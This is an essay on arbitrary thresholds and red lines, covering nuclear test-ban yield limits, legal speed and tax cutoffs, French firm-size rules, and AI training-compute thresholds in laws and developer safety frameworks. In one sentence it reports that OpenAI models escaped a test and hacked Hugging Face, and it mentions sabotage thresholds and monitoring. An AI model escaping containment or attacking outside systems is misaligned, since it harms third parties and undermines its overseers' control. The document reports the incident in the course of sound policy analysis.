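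The accused state usually knows its own yields better than anyone else. Chemical analysis of the debris can measure yield to within about 10 percent, but sharing the analysis could reveal the weapon's design. The accused may also suspect the accuser's motives. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan administration used doubts about verification to put off a complete test ban. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for an environmental group that was helping to monitor Soviet tests. But a Pentagon official who had just left the administration made much the same claim about his former colleagues.

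### "No gas" and no explosions

Schelling had suggested a way around such arguments in *Arms and Influence*. He pointed out that "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, and that "no gas" avoids them. Armies could in principle agree to use gas only in defence, or only against soldiers. But enemies who can barely communicate, and who may get only one chance, are unlikely to guess the same complicated rule, though they can both guess "none". Obama's "whole bunch" of chemical weapons left open the kind of questions that Schelling said "some gas" would raise.

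The break can be somewhere other than zero. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, whatever their size. Satellites and underwater microphones could detect those explosions well, so nobody had to estimate a yield. The United States and the Soviet Union still accused each other of letting radioactive debris from underground tests drift across borders. Both could keep testing underground, which made the treaty easy to accept but also meant that it did not reduce the number of tests.

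The nuclear powers negotiating a complete test ban first discussed how small an explosion to allow, but they disagreed on the limit. France and the United States endorsed a zero-yield ban in August 1995. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" without stating a yield. Its signatories understand this to mean any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one.

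The zero-yield limit marks a real physical break, below which the nuclear chain reaction dies out. The United States still blows up small amounts of plutonium underground in "subcritical" experiments, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty permits. But the energy released just above the break can be tiny, and it rises smoothly from there. Scientists in the tunnel can tell which side of the limit an experiment fell on, but seismologists in another country may not detect it.

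### Very small tests in Russia and China

In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. Senior advisers to the treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2019), responded that all signatories shared the zero-yield understanding. Their response settled what the rule was but left open whether Russia had broken it. In 2026 American officials were still accusing Russia, along with China, of nuclear tests, according to Newser's *US Says Nuclear Tests by China, Russia Compel It to Act* (2026).

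The charge against China became much more specific in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, said that China had held a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the 1996 treaty. DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near the Lop Nur test site, and that there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion".

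Independent experts were less sure. The CTBTO (2026) had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, but both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which its network can identify a nuclear test. NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. It found that the waves looked somewhat like those of an explosion, but an earthquake can produce a similar pattern at a single station. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

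If the event was a nuclear test, its size is also uncertain. NORSAR's Ben Dando told Brumfiel (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that the signal would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT. But a state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. In rock, this reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton test might look like one of 8 to 15 tons.

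More sensitive detection methods find more suspicious events, most of which are not nuclear tests. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of data from the region by comparing them with the waveforms of past events. The automatic search found 30 events, while the CTBTO's reviewed list had only one for the same period. The timing of the 30 suggested that mining and other industry had caused most of them. Under a total ban, analysts don't have to decide whether a test estimated at 160 kilotons exceeded a 150-kiloton limit, but they still have to distinguish a very small nuclear explosion from a quarry blast.

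Amid these doubts, Washington has since held quiet talks with China about its arsenal, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September, the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect muffled tests, as Trevithick reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). The treaty's procedures for investigating disputed events apply only after it enters into force, and nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so.

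### When a limit at a break is believable

Even under a total ban, a ten-ton test would change the military balance very little, so a defender would still need a large *V* to punish it. But a state caught testing can't argue that it only slightly exceeded the limit, so a breach is more alarming to everyone else if they can prove it.

A zero limit is credible only if outsiders can distinguish nothing from a little, or if the amount they might miss is too small to matter much. The test ban partly meets this condition. With a factor-of-two error, a test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons, while one estimated at 1 kiloton could have been between 0.5 and 2. But tests below 100 tons can help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and somewhat larger ones can improve more advanced designs. China, with 45 known tests, would probably learn more from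 each small test than the United States, which has conducted over a thousand.

A red line is also easier to hold if everyone starts on the permitted side, but Iran was already enriching uranium when Washington demanded zero enrichment. The nuclear powers that signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 had stopped testing or were about to, and no signatory has openly tested since.

A limit at zero also prohibits harmless or useful activity. The Soviet Union had used nuclear explosions for industrial work such as excavation, and the 1996 treaty banned these too. An exception would have been easy to abuse, because a peaceful device uses essentially the same technology as a weapon, as the U.S. Department of State acknowledged in its account of an earlier treaty. Weapons laboratories could no longer run full tests of safety and reliability and had to rely on simulations and smaller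 experiments. The U.S. budget that pays for maintaining weapons without tests was about $9 billion a year by 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, though much of that would have been necessary anyway.

The nuclear powers could accept a zero-yield limit because they already had working weapons and plenty of test data. Zero is much harder to accept when a country or company depends on the prohibited activity, and a party that badly wants a small amount has a strong reason to cheat where it won't be detected. An unproven breach can also weaken the ban for everyone. In October 2025, before his officials had made their case against China, President Trump said the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

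## Sharp thresholds and flexible standards in law

Governments struggled to enforce a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests abroad, but they enforce thousands of equally arbitrary limits at home. Speed and blood alcohol are both continuous quantities, and nothing special happens at 70 miles an hour. Police still ticket people for driving 80 where the limit is 70, and few people doubt that the government means to enforce it.

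### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a speed limit a bright-line rule because it depends on a fixed fact that is easy to check. The alternative is a standard, such as a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed, which a court applies afterward by using its judgment. Montana used such a standard for daytime driving in the late 1990s. Its supreme court struck the law down in 1998 because drivers couldn't tell what speed it allowed, and the state went back to a numerical limit.

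*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between a rule and a standard largely as a matter of cost. A rule, such as a speed limit, usually costs more to create because legislators have to work out the right number in advance. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, usually costs more to use because each driver has to work out what "reasonable" means, and a court may have to do so again afterwards.

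Rules are cheaper than standards for conduct that happens often. Suppose a speed limit costs $1 million to research and enact, and then $5 each time a driver or a court applies it. A standard costs only $100,000 to enact but $50 per use. The rule costs $900,000 more at the start and saves $45 per use, so it becomes cheaper after 20,000 uses. A busy road reaches that number in a day or so, but a law about a rare industrial accident might never reach it.

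A rule also lets the legislature work out most of what the law requires once, while a standard leaves that work to individual drivers, many of whom won't bother. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily find out beforehand how it applies to them.

The usual complaint about rules is that they catch the wrong people, and some of these mistakes come from keeping the rules simple. A speed limit of 70 penalises a careful driver doing 75 on an empty road and permits a reckless one doing 65 in fog. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when officials decide its content. Legislators could write a rule with different limits for fog, rain and worn tyres, and a court applying a standard could ignore all of these.

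A red line may apply to one government only a handful of times, so fixing a number in advance saves little effort. But a threat deters only if the target can work out beforehand what will trigger it, which favours a rule over a standard. Obama's "whole bunch" of chemical weapons was a standard and easy to draft, but his officials spent the next year working out what it meant.

### Sudden and gradual consequences

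Laws also differ in how abruptly their penalties increase. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, calls the relationship between blame and punishment "smooth" if a minuscule increase in blame brings a correspondingly small increase in punishment, and "bumpy" if a minuscule change in blame can change the punishment drastically. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, argues that the leading theories of punishment are fundamentally smooth, but that the law in practice is often bumpy.

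Here are two possible fines for speeding where the limit is 70. One is a flat $200 and the other is $10 for each mile an hour over the limit:

| Speed | Sudden fine | Gradual fine |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | $0 | $0 |
| 71 | $200 | $10 |
| 80 | $200 | $100 |
| 90 | $200 | $200 |
| 100 | $200 | $300 |

If a radar gun reads 71 for a driver doing 69, the mistake costs the driver $200 under the sudden fine and $10 under the gradual one. The sudden fine also gives a driver already doing 71 no reason to stay below 100.

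Both fines are bright-line rules, and Kolber stresses that the distinction between smooth and bumpy laws differs from the one between standards and rules. A court could fine every unreasonable driver $200, which would be a standard with a sudden consequence, or it could raise the fine with the degree of unreasonableness. Self-defence law is often bumpy despite being a standard, because courts focus much more on whether the defendant was reasonable enough than on how reasonable the defendant was.

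Kolber's later article *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2020) recommends smoothing parts of the law to make it less vulnerable to badly placed lines. This is attractive when nobody can justify the exact number. American and Soviet officials would have had much less to argue about if a reading of 160 kilotons had brought a slightly larger penalty than a reading of 150, instead of a charge of breaking the treaty.

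### Tax cutoffs in Pakistan

Economists have measured how people respond when a small step brings a sudden loss, and the clearest evidence comes from Pakistan's income tax. There, a higher tax rate applied to the taxpayer's whole income, rather than only to income above the cutoff as in most countries. Waseem reports in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* that a self-employed person earning 500,000 rupees would owe 12,500 rupees more tax after earning one more rupee. Someone earning 505,000 therefore took home less than someone earning 500,000.

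In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied the returns of every personal income tax filer for 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. They estimated how many people would have reported each income without the cutoffs by fitting a smooth curve to the income distribution, excluding the areas around the cutoffs. They also had to adjust for people's preference for round numbers, because almost 60 percent of the self-employed reported income in even thousands and the cutoffs were round numbers too.

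Kleven and Waseem found that taxpayers clustered just below every tax cutoff they examined, which economists call bunching. Among self-employed people who didn't report round-number incomes, the excess at most of the main cutoffs was 1.6 to 4.4 times the number of people expected in an average income band there without the cutoff, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 times among wage earners. Wage earners have less freedom to choose what they report because employers report their wages separately. About two-thirds of their bunching also appeared in the employer reports, so real changes in earnings probably caused much of it.

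In Pakistan, 50 to 80 percent of self-employed taxpayers and about 90 percent of wage earners with incomes just above a tax cutoff did not move below it, even though they could have taken home more by earning less. People with less experience of filing were more likely to make this mistake, which suggests that many didn't know the tax jumped at the cutoff. A government facing a red line has officials whose job is to watch the number, so I expect it to respond more sharply than the average Pakistani taxpayer.

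A 2008 reform gave wage earners the option of a schedule in which tax rose steeply above each cutoff but didn't jump. The bunching at the old cutoffs disappeared. Kleven and Waseem found either no bunching at the new cutoffs or a small amount that wasn't statistically significant.

### French firms with 49 employees

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council to represent staff, a health and safety committee, and a profit-sharing plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties using tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Its main results cover about 200,000 manufacturers.

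The number of firms normally falls in a regular pattern as firm size increases. France has more firms than this pattern predicts from about 46 to 49 employees, then a sharp drop near 50, and fewer firms than expected at all larger sizes. The researchers attribute the shortage of larger firms to a continuing cost per worker, equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. In their model, the regulations reduce French output by 3.4 percent. Much of this loss comes from unemployment, because French wages can't fall far enough to offset the extra cost. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3 percent.

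The 3.4 percent figure is seriously flawed because many of the firms "with 49 employees" had more. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form, the spike at 49 vanished. The share of firms declaring too few staff jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, those with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

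Firms risked little by under-reporting their headcount on the tax form, because it didn't affect their tax bill. But the declared figure was often the only one that unions and employees could look up, since the legal headcount was hard to calculate and wasn't public. The share of firms that had a works council, or were trying to elect one, rose from around 25 to 60 percent when the *declared* headcount passed 49. About 40 percent of firms just over the line still had neither a council nor an election under way.

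Garicano and colleagues report similar results from payroll data, because their estimate depends mainly on the shortage of larger firms rather than the spike at 49. This answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't deal with the firms that were legally over the threshold and ignored the duties. A model that assumes full compliance will misjudge what the duties cost, so I wouldn't put much weight on the 3.4 percent figure.

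The evidence that firms respond to the threshold is much stronger than the estimate of its cost. Some firms lied about their size. Others avoided the threshold legally, for example by employing fewer part-timers, hiring more skilled workers or splitting into smaller companies, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn’t always beautiful*. Iran similarly kept its stock of 20 percent enriched uranium gas below the amount needed for a bomb by converting some of it into oxide. Anyone who draws a line on a continuous scale should expect those it restricts to stay just below it, and should check whether the reported number is the one that matters.

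### Why people put up with arbitrary numbers

Nobody suddenly becomes wiser on their eighteenth birthday, and a driver slightly over the alcohol limit is hardly more dangerous than one slightly under it. People still accept both thresholds, even though they could easily argue for different numbers.

Legal thresholds are credible partly because they are published in advance. Everyone can look up the voting age years ahead, so nobody can complain that officials invented it to keep out one particular person. Rival states can publish their limits too. Netanyahu announced his limit on Iranian enrichment to the UN General Assembly, and the caps in the Iran nuclear deal are public.

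A neutral enforcer is much harder to find between rival states than in a domestic court. A judge who suspends a driver's licence gains nothing by it, and the driver can challenge the breath test and appeal. Between rivals, the defender usually measures the conduct, decides whether a breach has happened and carries out the punishment. International inspectors can take over some of the measuring, but governments still decide how to respond.

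Domestic enforcement is also routine. Courts handle so many speeding cases that nobody treats one as a test of the government's resolve, and a driver who gets away with speeding today may well get a ticket tomorrow. Red line breaches are rare and differ from one another, so leaders have to decide each time whether to act. UN sanctions after North Korea's nuclear tests came closest to a routine, but Russia and China ended the practice for long-range missile launches when they vetoed new sanctions in 2022.

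Small penalties help make legal thresholds credible, since few people will fight hard over a $100 fine. But they can't be essential, because most people also accept that a drunk driver may lose a licence and then a job. Governments can impose small penalties on each other through sanctions, but not through an air strike that might start a war.

These conditions make small steps worth punishing for their own sake. In the earlier example, enforcement did the defender 30 units of harm, which far outweighed a step worth 1. But a police officer risks very little by writing a ticket. If enforcement does the government only half a unit of harm, punishing a step worth 1 makes sense even if the threshold is just as arbitrary and the government cares nothing about its reputation.

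Citizens have some say over a legal threshold, and it applies to everyone. By contrast, the United States demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium but kept its own nuclear arsenal. Whatever the merits of that demand, Iran had little reason to regard it as a law that bound both sides.

### What a red line can borrow from law

Legislators often set a limit somewhat below the point of real danger. If serious harm begins at 70 on some scale, readings can be 5 too low, and a rival could advance another 10 before anyone responds, the limit should be no higher than 55. But anyone can do this sum and see that 56 is fairly harmless. Police can enforce the buffer anyway because issuing a ticket takes little effort, but a government contemplating force will be tempted to let the rival use it up. The one-year breakout time in the Iran deal was a buffer of this kind, and Iran used up most of it without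 triggering the snapback of sanctions.

A general standard can protect a fixed number against evasion. In California, a driver who stays below the posted limit can still break the law by going too fast for the weather. French courts can treat companies that are separate on paper as one "economic and social unit", which makes it harder to avoid a works council by splitting a firm in two. A red line could likewise cover any arrangement whose main purpose is to get around the number.

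When a rule also forbids evading its numerical limit, staying below the number no longer guarantees safety. That is tolerable when a court decides what counts as evasion. It is a bigger problem when the accuser decides, because the rival may conclude that it will be accused of a violation whatever it does. A narrower rule could list the forbidden workarounds and leave disputed cases to outside experts, but the parties would still have to accept the experts' verdict.

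Penalties that grow with the excess make measurement errors less serious and give a violator a reason to stop. But a rich driver may treat $10 per mile an hour as the price of arriving early, and a determined government may treat sanctions the same way. In the Pakistani reform, people kept their incomes below the cutoffs when the tax jumped there, but mostly ignored the cutoffs when it rose gradually. That suits a tax authority, which doesn't want to distort what people earn, but it is a drawback for a defender who wants a rival to stop at a particular point. One compromise is a modest fine for crossing the limit, say $50, plus $10 for each mile an hour beyond it.

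Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Pakistan didn't index its tax cutoffs to inflation, which ran at 8 to 20 percent a year, and revised them only every three or four years. In three years at those rates, a fixed cutoff loses between a fifth and two-fifths of its real value, and people move into higher brackets without becoming richer. Legislators can prevent this by including an adjustment formula or a fixed review date in the law. AI laws that set limits in computing power need such a provision even more.

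Revising a limit is riskier between rivals. Raising it soon after a breach looks like a retreat by the defender, and a rival that expects a higher limit next year has less reason to respect this year's. Agreeing on a schedule of revisions in advance avoids some of this, but it also lets the rival know how long to wait, as the expiry dates in the Iran deal did.

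## Training compute thresholds in AI law

Inflation made Pakistan's tax cutoffs out of date. Several AI laws have a faster version of the same problem because they set limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A developer would need about 10,000 of them running at that speed for a year to reach 10²⁶, the usual limit in American laws.

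Lawmakers chose training compute because it predicts capability fairly well and is easy to count. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text, and models that predict text better tend to perform better on other tasks. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and the company that supplies the chips can check it without seeing the model. Compute also tracks spending, so a high threshold spares small firms.

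But no new ability appears in a model just because its total passes 10²⁶.

### What crossing a threshold requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to data cited in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), about 20 publicly known models had crossed the European threshold three weeks before the revocation, and none had crossed the US one.

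American states then adopted the higher number. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes a law Illinois passed in July 2026 as very similar in scope to the other two.

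| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked | Notify the government, share safety test results, report how the model is secured |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Publish a report on each new model; companies with revenue above $500 million also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
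| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Enacted | Similar to California's |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 |

None of these laws prohibits a developer from crossing the threshold. In California, a company that trains a model with 10²⁷ operations faces a civil penalty only if it fails to meet the duties that then apply. The thresholds are therefore not red lines in the usual sense, where crossing the line is itself punished.

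California's bill also places light duties on developers. They have to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Light duties make an arbitrary threshold easier to defend, as small fines do for speed limits.

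The duties may soon get heavier. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended compulsory independent testing and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. He also wanted a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

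Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The recommended baseline standards would apply to all AI companies. If legislators tie the stronger powers to 10²⁶, developers will have much more reason to care whether a model falls above or below that threshold.

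### How a fixed number drifts

Each operation buys more capability than it did a year earlier, because researchers keep finding better training methods, model designs and data. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If the yearly gain is *g*, a level of capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take

10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. The table also shows a slower rate, since the sixfold figure is only an estimate:

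| Years later | FLOP needed, sixfold gain a year | FLOP needed, threefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

The compute needed falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 months at the sixfold rate, slightly longer than SB 53 has existed, and in 25 months at the threefold rate. Uranium enriched to 60 percent is as close to weapons grade now as it was in 2012, but a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today can do far more than one trained with the same amount two years ago.

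Training compute is also growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler, so the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

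As a compute threshold ages, it catches more large models that are well behind the frontier and misses more of the capable models that developers trained efficiently. Raising the threshold would reduce the first error but increase the second, and lowering it would do the reverse. Measuring compute more accurately wouldn't help much, because regulators could count every operation correctly and still misjudge how dangerous a model is.

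Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which keeps the regulator's workload manageable. But one company's enormous training run could raise the threshold enough to free its more efficient rivals from oversight.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶

By December 2026, some of the most capable models in the world had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that this was true of most Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, many used considerably less, and the compute totals include the later stages of training.

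Kaplan went further and suggested that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run, 机器之心 reports. He still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. But a company can run thousands of experiments to find a better method, then use it to train a model while staying under the threshold.

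The word "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions, so the disclosure doesn't show that the strongest Claude models fell below the threshold. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses, consistent with that wording, that several of Anthropic's Opus models fell below 10²⁶ and that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP determines both which companies count as frontier developers and which models require a transparency report. Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and its revenue then subjects it to heavier duties. But the law requires a transparency report only for new or substantially modified models above the threshold. A company could advance the state of the art with a model trained using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and not have to publish a report on it. If the company had never trained a model above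 the threshold, it would not be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

The Carnegie Endowment pointed out a similar gap in 2025. The latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below California's threshold, even though US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The EU is better placed, because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can also decide that a model below it poses systemic risk. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the large-developer threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵. At the sixfold rate, that change would offset about 15 months of drift.

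### Other ways to get more from less

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that let a developer build a more capable model without a matching rise in training compute, and propose a legal repair for each:

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further on selected data | About 2% better performance once this reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original |
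| Reuse | Trains a new model with help from an existing one | Up to 10 times less training compute | Adjust the total for the saving |
| Expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it | 20 to 76% less training compute | Adjust the total for the saving |
| More computation at the time of use | Lets the model work for longer or make many attempts | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more in use | Take computation in use into account |

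Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model on an older model's answers. If regulators decide that this method cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, they would treat the total as 2 × 10²⁶, which is over the American threshold. If another model used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and saved 60 percent through expansion, its adjusted total would be 1.25 × 10²⁶.

These adjustments would be hard to apply fairly. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. If the saving in the first example were really a factor of four, the model's adjusted compute would be 8 × 10²⁵, which is under the threshold. American and Soviet officials spent years arguing in this way over how to correct seismic readings for the rock in Kazakhstan.

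California's compute total includes fine-tuning, according to PolicyRisk. The EU's includes both fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised against counting fine-tuning because it usually needed only about 1 percent as much compute as the main training run. Their advice is now outdated. The main run accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its law, according to Epoch AI, but developers now rely much more on later training, synthetic data and learning from other models.

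The biggest gap in these thresholds is computation at the time of use, which neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one covered. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ if the model can reason for longer or try repeatedly. The effect can be large in practice. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated cyberattack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could finish the attack until testers let it process at least 30 million tokens, which are short pieces of text.

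A developer can't know before training how much computation users will later buy, so counting it would sacrifice one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, that developers can tell in advance whether a model will cross it. Heavy computation is expensive when millions of people use a model, but an attacker might need only one successful run.

Most of these techniques are ordinary engineering. Developers would fine-tune and reuse models even if no law mentioned compute, because doing so saves money and improves the models. Heim and Koessler describe efficiency gains as gradual technical progress rather than circumvention. A developer would be evading the threshold if it chose a worse method to stay under it, or left operations out of its count as some French firms left out employees.

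If evasion were common, models would probably bunch just below the 10²⁶ threshold. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that its models fell below the threshold for engineering reasons, since many were well below it and the company wants a lower one. A transparency report also costs very little compared with a large training run, so few developers would weaken a model to avoid writing one. That could change if crossing the threshold exposed them to compulsory testing or a shutdown order.

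Penalties can deter a company from hiding operations, but only a change in the law's coverage can deal with a company that honestly needs fewer of them.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter to identify which models regulators should examine. They would base the choice of safeguards on tests of what each model can do, not on compute. Such tests are a better guide to danger, but they take more work and can't begin until the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request, also supports compute as an initial filter and recommends combining it with other measures.

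Using a compute threshold as an initial filter is a good answer to the complaint about false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model that gets flagged only does some unnecessary paperwork and testing. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about misses, because a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may never get the follow-up tests.

Sara Hooker made the broader case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds don't account for what happens when people use a model. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the limited purpose a threshold should serve. Later events have supported Hooker's claim that the relationship is unstable, at least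 for a limit of 10²⁶ operations. But regulators who want to identify models before training still have no obvious substitute for compute.

California has to decide soon whether to change its compute threshold. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. All three considerations favour a threshold based on compute over one based on capability tests.

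The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the definition. If that took a year, developers could by then reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament, and the AI Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so.

California considered a threshold that would have adjusted as training became more efficient. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, which made the threshold closer to a standard than a bright-line rule. Legislators went back to a fixed number of operations, combined with a training cost above $100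 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

Another option is to select companies instead of models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of companies among the design decisions California still faces. SB 53 already uses revenue, but only for developers that have crossed the compute threshold. If revenue above $500 million were enough by itself to bring a company under the law, a large AI company couldn't leave the law's scope by training more efficiently, though a start-up with an equally capable model still could.

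## Capability thresholds set by AI developers

If compute serves only as a first filter, someone still has to test what each model can do and decide which safeguards it needs. The biggest AI developers already do this under their own safety frameworks. Each framework defines capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the company plans stronger safeguards or a halt.

AI models become more capable gradually, so developers had to choose where each capability level begins. They mostly describe the levels by what someone could do with the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical level for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, has four thresholds.

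| Company | Threshold | What the model can do | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm | Secure the model during development and add safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent | Add safeguards during development, and halt it until a Critical standard exists |
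| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them | Maintain at least its existing "ASL-3" protections |
| Anthropic | New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need | Extend those protections to more uses |
| Anthropic | High-stakes sabotage | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the model's abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
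| Anthropic | Automated research | Replace all its researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Strengthen security, log all critical development work and get an outside review |

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could, without further precautions, pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

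With these thresholds, the company that wants to advance also sets the line, measures its own position and decides whether to stop. In the earlier notation, *V* is whatever the company would lose with its staff, customers and regulators if it broke its word. The law adds only a little to this. Anthropic deals with statutes such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework on its legal duties and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond them.

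### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

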